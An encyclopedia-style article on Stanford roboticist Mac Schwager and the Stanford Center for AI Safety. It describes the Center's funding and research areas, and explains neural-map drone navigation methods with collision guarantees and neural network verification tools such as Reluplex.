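# Mac Schwager and the Stanford Center for AI Safety

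## The Center, its idea of safety, and Schwager's place in it

Mac Schwager is a roboticist and associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford University. He directs the Multi-robot Systems Lab, where he studies control, estimation and learning for groups of aircraft, cars and other robots. He is also an affiliated faculty member of the Stanford Center for AI Safety (the Center), but does not direct it. The Center is a research centre in Stanford's School of Engineering, with a membership programme for companies. It is separate from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco.

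Schwager took his first degree at Stanford in 2000, worked for two years as an automation engineer at Applied Materials, and finished a doctorate in mechanical engineering at MIT in 2009. He taught at Boston University before returning to Stanford in 2015, according to his Stanford University profile, *Mac Schwager*. In 2020 he and his colleagues published a method for planning the flights of several drones at once, which they had used to photograph a colony of more than 300,000 nesting pairs of Adélie penguins at Cape Crozier in Antarctica. The drones covered over two square kilometres in about three hours, whereas earlier surveys of the colony, with one drone and a human pilot, took more than two days. The method plans routes by solving a series of satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) problems, in which a solver looks for values that meet a set of logical and arithmetical conditions or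 shows that there are none.

### Directors, founding and money

Three professors direct the Center. Clark Barrett, a computer scientist, works on formal verification and on SMT solvers, the tool used in the penguin survey, and applies them to neural networks. Grace Gao works on navigation and Mykel Kochenderfer on decision-making under uncertainty, both in Schwager's department. Kiana Jafari is executive director. According to its *Executive Overview* (2026), a prospectus for companies, the Center has more than 16 affiliated professors across seven departments, 8 postdoctoral and visiting scholars and over 30 graduate students. Two of the three directors and three of the affiliates (Schwager, Somil Bansal and Marco Pavone) are in aeronautics and astronautics, which probably explains why aircraft and cars come up so often in the Center's work.

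The Center seems to date from 2018. The oldest archived copy of its website is from 25 October 2018, and the *Timeline of AI safety* notes that no launch announcement or more precise date could be found. Coursalytics' *Mykel Kochenderfer*, a third-party profile, also dates the start of his co-directorship to 2018. The Center was certainly running by March 2019, when Stanford University launched its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) and named the Center as a partner.

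Companies pay an annual fee to join the Stanford Center for AI Safety. In 2024 the fee was $100,000 for associate membership and $300,000 for core membership. By February 2026 there were three levels, at $50,000, $150,000 and $300,000. Members get contact with professors and students, and those at the top level also help define flagship research projects. A member may ask for additional funding to support a particular topic or the work of a named professor, but the programme director decides on the allocation. The Center shares the results of member-funded research with the public and releases its software as open source.

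In 2026, the Stanford Center for AI Safety listed the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, the consultancy Accenture, and NRI as its members. Its federal sponsors were the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It lists Ford, Siemens, IBM, GE Global Research, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute as additional sponsors. The Center does not say whether any of this money goes to Schwager's lab.

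### What the Center means by safety

The Stanford Center for AI Safety began with the technical mission of developing rigorous methods for building trustworthy AI systems and for establishing confidence in how they behave. It has since added education and policy, but its underlying argument has not changed. In an early, undated document for prospective members, the Center wrote that the algorithms for training AI systems are quite well understood, but that "it is very hard for humans to reason about machine-learned systems". It called this unsatisfactory for anyone who wants to use AI in safety-critical systems. The same paragraph appears in the 2024 and 2026 membership documents.

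A drone that steers by camera illustrates the argument. The drone is a cyber-physical system, a machine in which software senses and controls something physical. Suppose part of its software is a neural network that estimates the distance to the nearest wall from each camera image. The network is a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. Its designer can explain exactly how training works. The training program runs example images through the network and adjusts the network's internal numbers step by step to reduce the error in its estimates. But the designer cannot tell from this explanation what distance the network will report when the drone first meets a glass door.

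Before anyone can call the drone safe, somebody has to write a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do, such as "The drone never comes within 20 centimetres of a solid surface." Verification means proving mathematically that a model of the drone meets the specification. Validation means gathering evidence, often by test or simulation, that the drone behaves acceptably in its intended use, for instance by flying it down 500 simulated corridors and counting the collisions. A proof covers every case in the model but doesn't cover anything the model leaves out, such as glare on the lens. Test flights can include real glare, but they cover only the cases that somebody tried.

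Kochenderfer prefers to compare AI safety to aviation. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety*, he held up models of the Wright Flyer and an early airliner built only a few decades later, and credited the improvement since then to small steps that involved both risk-taking and repeated testing. His example illustrates validation more than verification, and the Center has always accommodated both.

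The Center's older documents divide the research into three topics. Formal techniques cover writing specifications, verifying systems against them, generating test cases automatically, and analysing adversarial robustness, which is how well a system withstands inputs altered to fool it. Learning and control covers robots and other agents that explore, plan and act without doing damage. Transparency covers fairness, explanation, and diagnosing and repairing faults.

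The February 2026 overview has five areas instead:

- autonomous and safety-critical systems
- verification, validation and assurance
- foundation model safety
- human-AI collaboration and oversight
- trustworthy AI, governance and policy

Foundation models are large models, such as language models, that developers adapt to many tasks. The older list had no heading for them, and neither does the home page of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which keeps the three old topics and adds governance and human-AI interaction. The Center therefore currently publishes two different lists of five topics. Schwager's work fits most naturally under autonomous systems, for which the overview's examples include self-driving cars, aircraft, surgical robots and power grids.

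None of these research areas is devoted to existential risk, but Barrett wrote in *Clark Barrett*, a short Future of Life Institute profile, that it is one of the aspects of AI safety the Center cares about. The Center's ordinary work includes techniques for understanding, decomposing and explaining AI systems, and he expects these to be crucial for reducing existential risk too as the systems grow more complicated.

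### Five obstacles to a proof

The fullest statement of this way of thinking by anyone at the Center is *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017), whose first version, from July 2016, predates the Center. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford roboticist who, like Schwager, is one of the affiliated faculty, wrote it with Sanjit Seshia and Shankar Sastry of the University of California, Berkeley. The paper starts from the three inputs a verification program needs: a model of the system, *S*; a model of its environment, *E*; and the property to prove, Φ. The program determines whether *S* satisfies Φ in *E*. If not, it typically gives a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails. For the drone, *S* is the flight software and the airframe, *E* is the building with everything in it, and Φ is the 20-centimetre rule. All three are hard to write down once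 a learned component is involved, and the paper's five challenges follow from that.

The first difficulty is modelling the environment. Someone verifying a device driver knows exactly how the driver and its surroundings interact, and can let the surroundings do anything within a few constraints. In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. A model that permits every conceivable behaviour doesn't help, because the verifier will report many crashes that would never happen. Seshia and colleagues propose that the system should work out which assumptions about its surroundings are enough to guarantee Φ, and then monitor those assumptions while it runs. The drone's guarantee might hold as long as the light is good and nothing nearby moves faster than a walking person; when either assumption fails, the drone can detect that its guarantee has lapsed. Ideally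 the assumptions would be as weak as possible, but they also have to be easy to check and, where a human operator is involved, easy to understand, so the designer may have to settle for stronger ones. In 2017 Seshia and colleagues had managed this only in simple cases.

Nobody knows how to write a formula that separates images of people from images of everything else, so a vision network has no obvious specification Φ of its own. Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behaviour of the whole machine instead. A rule such as "Keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to state and makes no reference to neural networks. This is a sensible move, but it shifts much of the difficulty to *E*. The specification no longer has to define a wall in pixels, but to prove that the whole drone obeys the distance rule, the verifier still needs a model of how walls turn into pixels.

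The learned component is also a problem for *S*. Unlike a conventional program, which changes only when somebody edits it, a learning system may keep changing as new data arrive. Even a frozen network has non-linear parts and, in the paper's example, thousands of parameters. Large models now have many billions, so the difficulty remains. The authors want abstractions of networks that are simple enough for existing tools to handle, and they want the model of the whole system to account for a network's uncertainty about its own output.

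The two remaining challenges concern tools and design. Verification owes its success with computer chips to fast solvers, and AI needs comparable engines for producing realistic training and test data and for answering quantitative questions, such as how likely a failure is. Most existing tools answer only yes or no. A design process whose products are correct by construction would be even better, because it would make a separate proof unnecessary. Engineers have theories for assembling digital circuits this way, but the paper reports that they had none for systems that mix learned and ordinary parts, and that it was unclear how much could be settled during design and how much had to wait until the system was running. The authors suggest combining work at both stages.

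Sadigh is interested in the people who share the robot's surroundings. The 2017 paper reports early work on modelling human drivers from experiments in driving simulators, and human behaviour is one reason *E* is so hard to specify. In August 2020 she spoke alongside Kochenderfer and Barrett at the Center's session on AI safety, held during the annual meeting of the Stanford Computer Forum, the university's industry programme in computing. Her talk on the programme of the Center's own *Annual Meeting* a year later was "The Role of AI Safety in Human-Robot Interaction", and in 2022 she spoke on how assistive robots learn from interactions.

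She also ran a weekly AI safety seminar with visiting speakers in spring 2018, before the earliest archived copy of the Center's website. The schedule in Stanford University's *CS 521* covers a broader range of topics than the formal-methods paper. James Kapinski of Toyota spoke on verifying cyber-physical systems with learned components. He described one approach that searches for behaviour that breaks a requirement, and another that learns a candidate safety certificate from simulations and then checks it with automated reasoning. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, talked about training systems for goals that have no simple measure. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, discussed why regulating artificial general intelligence would be nearly impossible and what might change that. The Center still lists the seminar, which faculty now take turns leading.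 According to Stanford University's *Speaker Schedule (2023)*, Schwager gave a talk there in May 2023 on planning safe robot motion with neural maps.

### Schwager in the Center's documents

Schwager was not among the four professors in the Stanford Center for AI Safety's early membership document, which lists Barrett, Kochenderfer, Sadigh and David Dill, who works on formal verification. The document is hard to date, but its contact person is Anthony Corso, who was executive director in July 2022, so at least the last revision is probably from around then. Schwager's absence doesn't prove much, since Gao, now a co-director, is missing too. By 2024 the team had grown to fifteen professors, including Schwager. He is also in the 2026 overview and on the Center's current staff page, *Our People*. None of these documents gives the date he joined.

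In 2024 the Stanford Center for AI Safety described Schwager's work as algorithms for control, estimation and learning in groups of autonomous aircraft, cars and robots, nearly the same wording as his own web page, *Mac Schwager*. In its column on each professor's connection to AI safety, the 2026 overview lists multi-robot systems and "distributed safe coordination" for aircraft, cars and collaborative robots. This version adds the word "safe", and "distributed" means that the robots work out their actions among themselves, without a central computer. Both short descriptions leave out the part of his research closest to the Center's argument. His Stanford University publication list includes papers on collision avoidance in learned maps, exact analysis of neural networks and statistical guarantees for robot performance.

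Three of Schwager's courses are in the overview's catalogue of AI safety teaching. Principles of Robot Autonomy I is the first half of a two-part course whose second half Sadigh and Pavone teach. Advanced Feedback Control Design covers controllers that correct a machine's motion as it goes, and State Estimation and Filtering covers estimating a machine's position and speed from noisy sensors. These are core engineering courses that any robotics programme might offer, and they count as AI safety courses only under a broad definition, although a camera-steered drone would be unsafe without what they teach. The Stanford Center for AI Safety lists the control course in winter and the estimation course in spring, which was correct for 2024–25, but in 2025–26 Schwager taught estimation in winter and control in spring.

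The staff page of the Stanford Center for AI Safety is also out of date on Schwager's rank, still calling him an assistant professor. He has been an associate professor since 2021, with a courtesy appointment in computer science, according to Stanford University, and the programme of the Center's 2022 workshop, Stanford University's *Day 1*, already listed him at that rank. The staff page includes four of the ten doctoral candidates whose dissertations he supervises among the Center's graduate students: Tim Chen (safety in learned environments), Aaron Feldman (statistical performance guarantees), Polo Contreras (multi-robot systems) and Jiankai Sun (reliable and efficient AI systems). Supervising them ties him to the Center more closely than a mention in a prospectus does. Schwager is also a faculty affiliate of HAI, according to Stanford HAI's *Mac Schwager*.

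### The annual meetings

The Center holds a public meeting each year, and the agendas show how often Schwager has spoken and how the Center's interests have changed. Up to 2023, most talks were about robots, vehicles and the analysis of neural networks. Jan Leike's 2022 talk on alignment at OpenAI was an exception. Stanford University's *Stanford AI for Safety 2023 Annual Meeting* lists a panel from four aviation companies and a single talk on foundation models. A year later, the Center gave most of the day to language models and generative AI.

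The shift has not been steady. The tentative agenda in the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Annual Meeting 2025* went back to vehicles, with speakers from Waymo, NVIDIA and Torc. The programme for October 2026, in the Center's *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026*, focuses again on language models, though it is subject to change. It lists speakers from the AI developers Anthropic and Cohere and from Transluce, a non-profit research lab. The student talk also applies stress testing, a method with roots in aircraft safety, to language models.

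| Meeting | Schwager speaking | Other speakers and subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2020 (online session) | No | Kochenderfer, Barrett, Sadigh |
| 14 September 2021 | No | Sadigh on human-robot interaction; Barrett on neural network analysis; NASA on assured autonomy |
| 12 July 2022 | Yes: "Reimagining Robot Autonomy with Neural Environment Representations" | Pavone on run-time monitoring; Barrett on certified robustness; Leike on alignment |
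| 16 August 2023 | No | Gao on vehicle localisation; Sanmi Koyejo on foundation models; aviation panel |
| 28 August 2024 | No | Max Lamparth on language models in high-stakes decisions; Diyi Yang on risks of large language models |
| 22 September 2025 (tentative) | No | Bansal on open-world safety; Waymo; NVIDIA; Barrett on verifiable code generation |
| 5 October 2026 (subject to change) | No | Kochenderfer; Anthropic on safeguards; Cohere on language model safety; Transluce on evaluating AI companions |

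Schwager has given one talk in seven meetings, which is normal for an affiliate. Pavone, Koyejo, Yang and Bansal have also given one each, and Sadigh, with three, is the outlier. The 2025 poster session is a better sign of how loosely Schwager's lab is connected to these events. None of his ten doctoral students is on the Center's published list of presenters. The list does include Daniel Neamati, who had a poster on 3D map localisation and has Schwager as a dissertation reader.

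## Schwager's talks of 2022 and 2023: safe paths through learned maps

At the Center's workshop on 12 July 2022, Schwager had half an hour for "Reimagining Robot Autonomy with Neural Environment Representations". The agenda gives only this title, and no recording seems to be public. That autumn he gave a talk with almost the same title, *Re-imagining Robot Autonomy with Neural Environment Representations*, at a conference held by the chip maker NVIDIA. According to the abstract, the talk was about how robots can use these representations for perception, motion planning, manipulation and simulation. The representations are 3D maps in the form of deep networks, which can generate photorealistic images of a place from new viewpoints. The July talk probably covered much the same material.

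Schwager spoke on "Safe Robot Planning with Neural Environment Representations" in the CS 521 seminar on 31 May 2023. The abstract on Stanford University's schedule repeats the earlier one and adds a question: "How can we preserve safety guarantees while using such representations?" His lab had posted a first answer three months before the talk.

Four papers from 2021 to 2024 develop the navigation side of this work. Timothy Chen, the doctoral student whose topic the Center lists as safety in learned environments, co-authored all four. The papers' funding notes list NASA, the Office of Naval Research, the Toyota Research Institute and several others, but not the Center.

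### Flying through a radiance field

A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network that takes a position and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. The density is the chance, per unit of distance, that a ray of light stops at that point, so it should be close to zero in open air and high at a wall. To render an image, a program follows a ray from the camera through each pixel and averages the colours along it, weighting each colour by the density at its point and the chance that the light got that far. Training uses ordinary photographs with known or estimated camera positions, and requires no measured distances or labelled walls. The program renders the same views, compares them with the photographs pixel by pixel, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference in colour.

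Adamkiewicz, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Vision-Only Robot Navigation in a Neural Radiance World*, developed a method for flying a drone with a single camera through such a map, which later papers call NeRF-Nav. The planner begins with a rough route, which is a straight line or a shortest path found on a coarse grid. It represents the drone's body as a set of points. At each step of the route, it multiplies the density at every body point by the distance that point travels, adds up the products, and adds a penalty for control effort. Gradient descent then shifts the waypoints to lower the total. Each waypoint consists only of a position and a heading, because a quadrotor's tilt and thrust follow from how those change over time, a property called differential flatness. Using this property keeps the planner to motions the drone can perform.

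The drone also has to estimate its pose (its position and orientation). A filter predicts the pose from the previous estimate and the last command, renders a few hundred selected pixels of what the camera should see from there, and compares them with the real image. It then adjusts the estimate to reduce both the colour mismatch and the departure from the predicted motion. After carrying out the first action of the plan, the drone takes a new picture, updates its pose estimate and optimises the rest of the route again.

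Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a playground, a church and Stonehenge. They trained the NeRFs on images of 3D models but counted collisions against the models, so errors in the learned map could show up as crashes. In the playground, the density penalty and the drone's overlap with the model's surfaces fell together, and the final route had no overlap. At Stonehenge, after a vertical disturbance, the planner sent the drone over an arch that it had originally planned to fly under. Without replanning, a disturbance ended in a crash. But the method was far too slow for a real drone. The first plan took about 20 seconds, each later plan 2 seconds and each pose estimate 4 seconds, while a simulated time step lasted a tenth of a second.

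Avoiding high density also doesn't necessarily limit the chance of a collision. Density describes what happens to light, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues assume that it is a strong proxy for what happens to a solid body. That assumption can easily fail at a clean glass door, which lets light through but blocks a robot. The planner also weighs collision against effort, so it can choose a route that clips a corner if the detour takes enough effort. The paper connects the collision penalty to a probability through Boole's inequality, by which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The paper appears to print the inequality the wrong way round, which makes the sum a lower bound. The correct inequality would make the sum an upper bound on the risk, but the planner never requires that sum to stay below any particular value.

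### Putting a number on the risk

Chen, Culbertson and Schwager (2023), in *CATNIPS*, supplied the missing limit. They treat the map as a Poisson point process, a standard model of points that fall at random in space, more thickly in some places than in others. The intensity at each location is the NeRF's density divided by the area of a pixel. Integrating the intensity over a region gives Λ, the expected number of points there, and the chance that the region contains no points at all is exp(−Λ). If the region is the space the robot's body occupies, and any point inside it counts as a collision, then

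P(collision) = 1 − exp(−Λ).

When Λ = 0.05, exp(−0.05) is about 0.951, so the collision probability is about 4.9%. When Λ = 1, the probability is about 63%. If a user will accept a 5% chance of collision, the planner must keep Λ below about 0.0513.

Chen and his co-authors justify the formula by connecting it to how a NeRF works. They imagine a beam one pixel wide that travels from the camera until it meets a random point. They prove that the average colour of the point it meets equals the colour the NeRF renders, provided that density and colour are constant across the beam's width. The rendering formula already included the factor exp(−Λ), as the chance that light reaches a given depth.

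To plan a route, the program divides the scene into small cubes and integrates the intensity over each. For each cube, it adds up the values of all the cubes the robot could touch if its centre were anywhere inside that cube. It treats the robot as a sphere, so orientation doesn't matter. The program rules out cubes where the collision probability exceeds the user's limit. It then searches for a chain of permitted cubes to the goal, widens the chain into a tube of boxes, and fits smooth Bézier curves inside it. A Bézier curve never leaves the region its control points span, so if all its control points are in a box, the whole curve is too.

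The guarantee applies to each position on the route, not to the whole flight. Suppose a drone passes through twenty positions that do not overlap, each with Λ = 0.05. Poisson counts in separate regions add up, so the total Λ is 1 and the chance of hitting something along the way is 63%. Most routes run mainly through empty space, where the risk is much lower, and in the paper's tests the chosen limit tended to hold for whole routes as well. The theorem also corrects for the error of interpolating density within a cube, but Chen and colleagues set this correction to zero in practice because the results looked safe without it.

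In a later version of the paper, the user sets an acceptable volume of overlap, which is small, and the probability (95% or 99% in the tests) that the overlap stays below it. The tests covered simulated Stonehenge and two real scenes, with 100 routes in each. In every setting, the share of positions within the allowed overlap exceeded the chosen probability. NeRF-Nav produced some routes with collisions however heavily the experimenters weighted its collision penalty. A simpler planner, which treated everything above a fixed density as solid, did well at Stonehenge, but the same cutoff was unsafe in the real scenes. CATNIPS lets a user choose a probability without first learning what density means in each new map, which is probably the best practical argument for it. A real drone then made twelve flights without a collision, replanning on the way in two of them.

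The first version reportedly replanned 50 times a second on a desktop computer. The later one made about three plans a second on a laptop and also needed about a second to prepare the map.

### Ellipsoids with a surface

Schwager's lab then moved from NeRFs to Gaussian splatting, which stores a scene as many small, semi-transparent ellipsoids. Each has a centre, a shape, an opacity and a colour, and training adjusts them until the rendered images match the photographs. In a simulated Stonehenge, Gaussian splatting recovered shapes much closer to the original than a NeRF did, with an average mismatch of 0.031 against 0.081 in the scene's own units. Planning is also simpler, because there are exact tests for whether two ellipsoids touch.

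Chen, Shorinwa and colleagues (2024), in *Splat-Nav*, enclose the robot in an ellipsoid, or more simply a sphere, and check it against the ellipsoids in the map. For a robot *a* and an obstacle *b* with centres μ and shape matrices Σ, they define

K(s) = (μ_b − μ_a)ᵀ [Σ_a/(1 − s) + Σ_b/s]⁻¹ (μ_b − μ_a)

for s between 0 and 1. The two are clear of each other exactly when some value of s makes K(s) greater than 1. For spheres, the test reduces to the familiar rule that the distance between the centres must exceed the sum of the radii. Take a drone of radius 25 cm and a spherical splat of radius 5 cm, with 40 cm between their centres. K reaches its maximum at s = 1/6, where it is 0.4²/0.3², or about 1.8, so the drone is clear.

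The program finds a good s by halving the search interval ten times, for many ellipsoids in parallel. If it stops slightly short of the best s, it gets a K that is too low, which may cause a false alarm but cannot make it miss a collision. It uses these tests to build flat walls between the drone and nearby ellipsoids, joins the enclosed spaces into a corridor, and fits Bézier curves inside, as CATNIPS does. A companion program locates the drone by matching features in the camera image with those in an image rendered from the map.

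Planning ran at more than 2 Hz and localisation at about 25 Hz. In a cluttered indoor maze, the drone flew to a keyboard, a beach ball, a phone book and a microwave, which the operators specified in words. Ten repetitions for each of the four goals under each of three control schemes make 120 flights, though the paper also gives totals of 124 and 126. One flight ended in a collision. The drone was relying on the map to locate itself, and its camera faced the edge of the scene, where the training photographs were sparse and the map was poor. The planner's proof did not prevent the collision because the drone was not where the software had placed it.

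### Correcting the pilot

Splat-Nav plans whole routes through a finished map. *SAFER-Splat* (Chen, Swann and colleagues, 2024) checks each command just before the drone carries it out, while the drone is still building the map. The command can come from a planner or a human pilot.

The method uses a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. Here *h* is the squared distance from the drone's centre to an ellipsoid, minus the square of the drone's radius plus a buffer. The maximum rate at which *h* may fall shrinks as *h* does. In a simplified version with distance in place of *h* and a rate constant of one per second, a drone may approach a wall at up to 2 m/s from two metres away and 20 cm/s from 20 cm away, and must stop approaching at the limit. The real drone takes acceleration commands, so the actual condition also involves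 its velocity and the ellipsoid's curvature.

Among all accelerations that satisfy the condition for every ellipsoid, the filter picks the one closest to the command, so a safe command goes through unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove that a drone that starts in the safe region always has at least one permitted acceleration, which is to brake in proportion to its speed. Without a permitted acceleration, the filter would offer no protection. Sylvia Herbert of the University of California, San Diego, told the CS 521 seminar in April 2023 that barrier functions are simple but hard to find, according to Stanford University's schedule. With a splat map, the distance to each ellipsoid provides one directly.

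In simulation, the filter was safer than an earlier one based on NeRFs and 20 to 50 times faster. In the real flights, the drone sent its images to a desktop computer, which trained a map of 150,000 to 300,000 ellipsoids and corrected commands 15 times a second. The filter came on after 5 to 30 seconds of flight. In three test environments, a pilot repeatedly tried to crash the drone into obstacles and failed. On some flights the drone crossed the safety limit by 1 to 4 mm. The authors attribute this to its low-level controller, probably because of disturbed air near obstacles.

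*SemSafe-3DGS* (2026) independently tests SAFER-Splat on four of the scenes chosen for SAFER-Splat's original tests, and the older filter still performs well on them. SAFER-Splat had an average safety rate of 99.5%. The new paper's barrier, which needs less computation, reached 98.75% or 99.25% depending on its setting and kept larger clearances on average.

Other researchers have extended the approach to different machines. *ReMoSPLAT* (2025) applies it to mobile manipulators, which are robot arms on moving bases. *FOCI* (2026) represents both robot and scene as Gaussians and penalizes overlap between them, so, like NeRF-Nav, it trades off collision avoidance against other aims. Schwager's lab has meanwhile turned to maps that several robots build together, in two 2025 papers, HAMMER and SIREN. He still included safety when he presented the subject at the University of Pennsylvania in March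 2025. The abstract in GRASP Lab's *Spring 2025 GRASP on Robotics* (2025) said robots would gain new abilities "while preserving safety".

### When the map is wrong

All these guarantees are proved for the learned map, which is the model of the environment, *E*, in Seshia and colleagues' framework. They hold in the real world only as far as the map is accurate. Chen and colleagues concede this in the Splat-Nav paper: "we cannot avoid what we cannot see".

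Splat-Nav and SAFER-Splat both measured simulated clearances against the splat map itself, because no better model of the real scenes was available. Much of the simulation evidence can therefore show that the mathematics and code work, but not that the map is accurate. The real flights are better evidence, though they took place in a handful of prepared scenes.

Small errors in a surface are the easiest to handle, because the planner can enlarge the ellipsoids or keep a wider buffer, though someone still has to decide by how much. A Gaussian has no edge, so Splat-Nav cuts each one off at one standard deviation, a surface that encloses only about 20% of its mass. Splat-Nav uses this cutoff because it matched the depth in rendered images, and leaves calibration to future work. *2DGS-Planner* (2026) gives a reason for caution, because in its maps of flat Gaussian disks, the rendered picture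 can look right while individual disks lie well away from the visible surface. A planner that checked disks one by one would then avoid the wrong shapes, so *2DGS-Planner* measures clearances from the rendered surface.

*Conflict-Aware Active Perception and Control in 3D Gaussian Splatting Fields* (2026) treats the distance to each splat as uncertain and averages over the worst cases. For a splat 1 m away with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the average distance in the worst 5% of cases is about 79 cm. This is more principled than a fixed buffer, but a splat's spread comes from fitting its shape to photographs, and it isn't obvious that it also measures the error in the splat's position. CATNIPS has a similar weakness, since NeRF training optimises for correct average colours and doesn't test the collision probabilities that the planner later derives from the density.

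Unseen regions are a harder problem, because a splat map has no ellipsoids where no camera has looked, and those places look the same as empty air. Enlarging the ellipsoids doesn't help with an obstacle that has none, and *Splat-Nav* calls this a fundamental limitation of the map. Building the map in flight helps only once the camera has pointed at the unseen region. *Splat-CBF* (2026) therefore combines a safety filter with the choice of informative camera views. A more cautious planner could also treat unobserved space as solid, but it would then refuse some routes that are actually clear.

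Moving objects break the assumption most directly. Splat-Nav was tested only in static scenes. Splat-Nav argues that its planner is fast enough for changing scenes if it has an up-to-date map, but at two plans a second, a drone flying at 1.5 m/s, the top speed in the tests, covers 75 cm between plans. SAFER-Splat reacts faster and updates its map continually, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the map may not be accurate enough when things move, and they leave moving objects to future work. CATNIPS suggests adjusting the collision estimate in flight using measured distances to nearby obstacles. This would partly provide the run-time monitoring of assumptions that Seshia and colleagues recommend.

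## Verification: proving what a neural network can output

The planners in Schwager's talks find a safe route through a learned map. Separate research at Stanford examines a neural network on its own and proves which outputs the network can and cannot produce. Most of this work is on ReLU networks, whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) was one of the first practical tools for verifying neural networks. All five authors were at Stanford, and three of them (Barrett, Kochenderfer and Dill) later belonged to the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which was founded about a year after the paper appeared. The Center says the algorithm won a 2024 CAV Award, named after a conference on computer-aided verification.

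### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

The test case was ACAS Xu, a system under development that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its logic was originally a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out a bad advisory in an untested encounter.

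To prove a rule, Reluplex searches for an input that breaks it. If it were known which units were on and which were off, the network would reduce to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, could then find a violation or show that none exists. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Simplex starts from values that break some of the limits and repairs them one at a time, and Reluplex extends this process to avoid trying every combination. It gives each ReLU unit one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't fit the ReLU function.

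The small network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) outputs the absolute value of x. Reluplex can check, for example, whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. All variables start at 0, so the output is too low and Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The output is the sum of the two units, so Reluplex also raises the first unit's outgoing value to 0.5. That unit's incoming value is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 too. The incoming value equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0, so the search ends with x = 0.5.

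Repairs don't always work, so after five repairs to the same unit, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, and it doesn't need to split a unit whose incoming value can only be positive. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

Katz and colleagues checked ten rules. Under one, a network must never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This rule held on all 42 networks they tested, and the checks took just under eight hours in total. Under another, a network must output a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Proving this for one network took 5.4 hours. Stanford HAI's *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* (2019) gives 1.5 hours, perhaps from a different run.

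Reluplex also found a real fault in one network, after 11 hours. When vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should have output either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict", but for at least one input it output neither. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and the researchers later corrected the counterexample in a different network. Reluplex timed out on one of the ten rules, and on another it timed out for four of the 45 networks.

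These results are slightly weaker than mathematical proofs, because the program uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. It measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrects it if it is too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The rules also cover only the networks' advisories. The paper leaves to future work the question of whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids a collision, which depends on how both aircraft fly.

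In 2019, Barrett's group and its collaborators followed Reluplex with Marabou, a framework for verifying and analysing neural networks. Barrett and Kochenderfer also co-wrote a survey of verification algorithms that year. Barrett's 2025 talk at the Center, on verifiable code generation, suggests his interests have since broadened.

### From one polyhedron to the next

Reluplex checks one property at a time. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2020) instead computes a complete description of the network. As long as no unit switches on or off, a ReLU network's output is affine, a linear function of the input plus a constant. The inputs that share an on-off pattern form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and together these polyhedra cover the input space.

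The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has two units and one input, so its polyhedra are just intervals:

| Interval | First unit | Second unit | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | off | off | 0 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | on | off | x |
| x ≥ 1 | on | on | 1 |

The fourth pattern, with only the second unit on, would need an x that is both below 0 and above 1, so RPM never has to check it. The search starts at x = 0.5, where the first unit is on and the second is off. This gives the middle interval, with walls at 0 and 1. Crossing the wall at 1 switches the second unit on and leads to the right-hand interval, while crossing the one at 0 switches the first unit off and leads to the left-hand interval. Neither of these intervals has any other neighbour, so the search is complete.

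A reachable set can now be computed piece by piece. The forward reachable set contains every output that a given set of inputs can produce. For inputs from −1 to 2, it is the interval from 0 to 1. The backward reachable set contains every input that leads to a given set of outputs. For f(x) ≥ 0.8, the left piece contributes nothing, the middle piece contributes 0.8 to 1, and the right piece contributes everything from 1 upwards, so the backward reachable set is exactly x ≥ 0.8. Given the same condition, Reluplex would return a single example, such as x = 0.8, or report that there was none.

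In a real network, each unit contributes one linear constraint to a polyhedron, and most of these are redundant. RPM solves small optimisation problems to find the constraints that form the polyhedron's walls. Crossing a wall is also harder than in the example, because switching a unit in an early layer can affect units in later layers. Vincent and Schwager (2022) prove which units have to switch in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, an extended version of the first paper.

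The 2020 paper tests the method on a 12-unit network trained to predict how a damped pendulum moves over a tenth of a second. Joining fifty copies end to end gives a 600-unit network that predicts five seconds of motion. RPM found 2,781 polyhedra in this network in 87 seconds on a 2013 laptop. It then computed which starting states bring the pendulum almost to rest at the bottom, and all of them had positive angles. A real pendulum behaves the same way on both sides, so the exact analysis revealed an error in the learned model.

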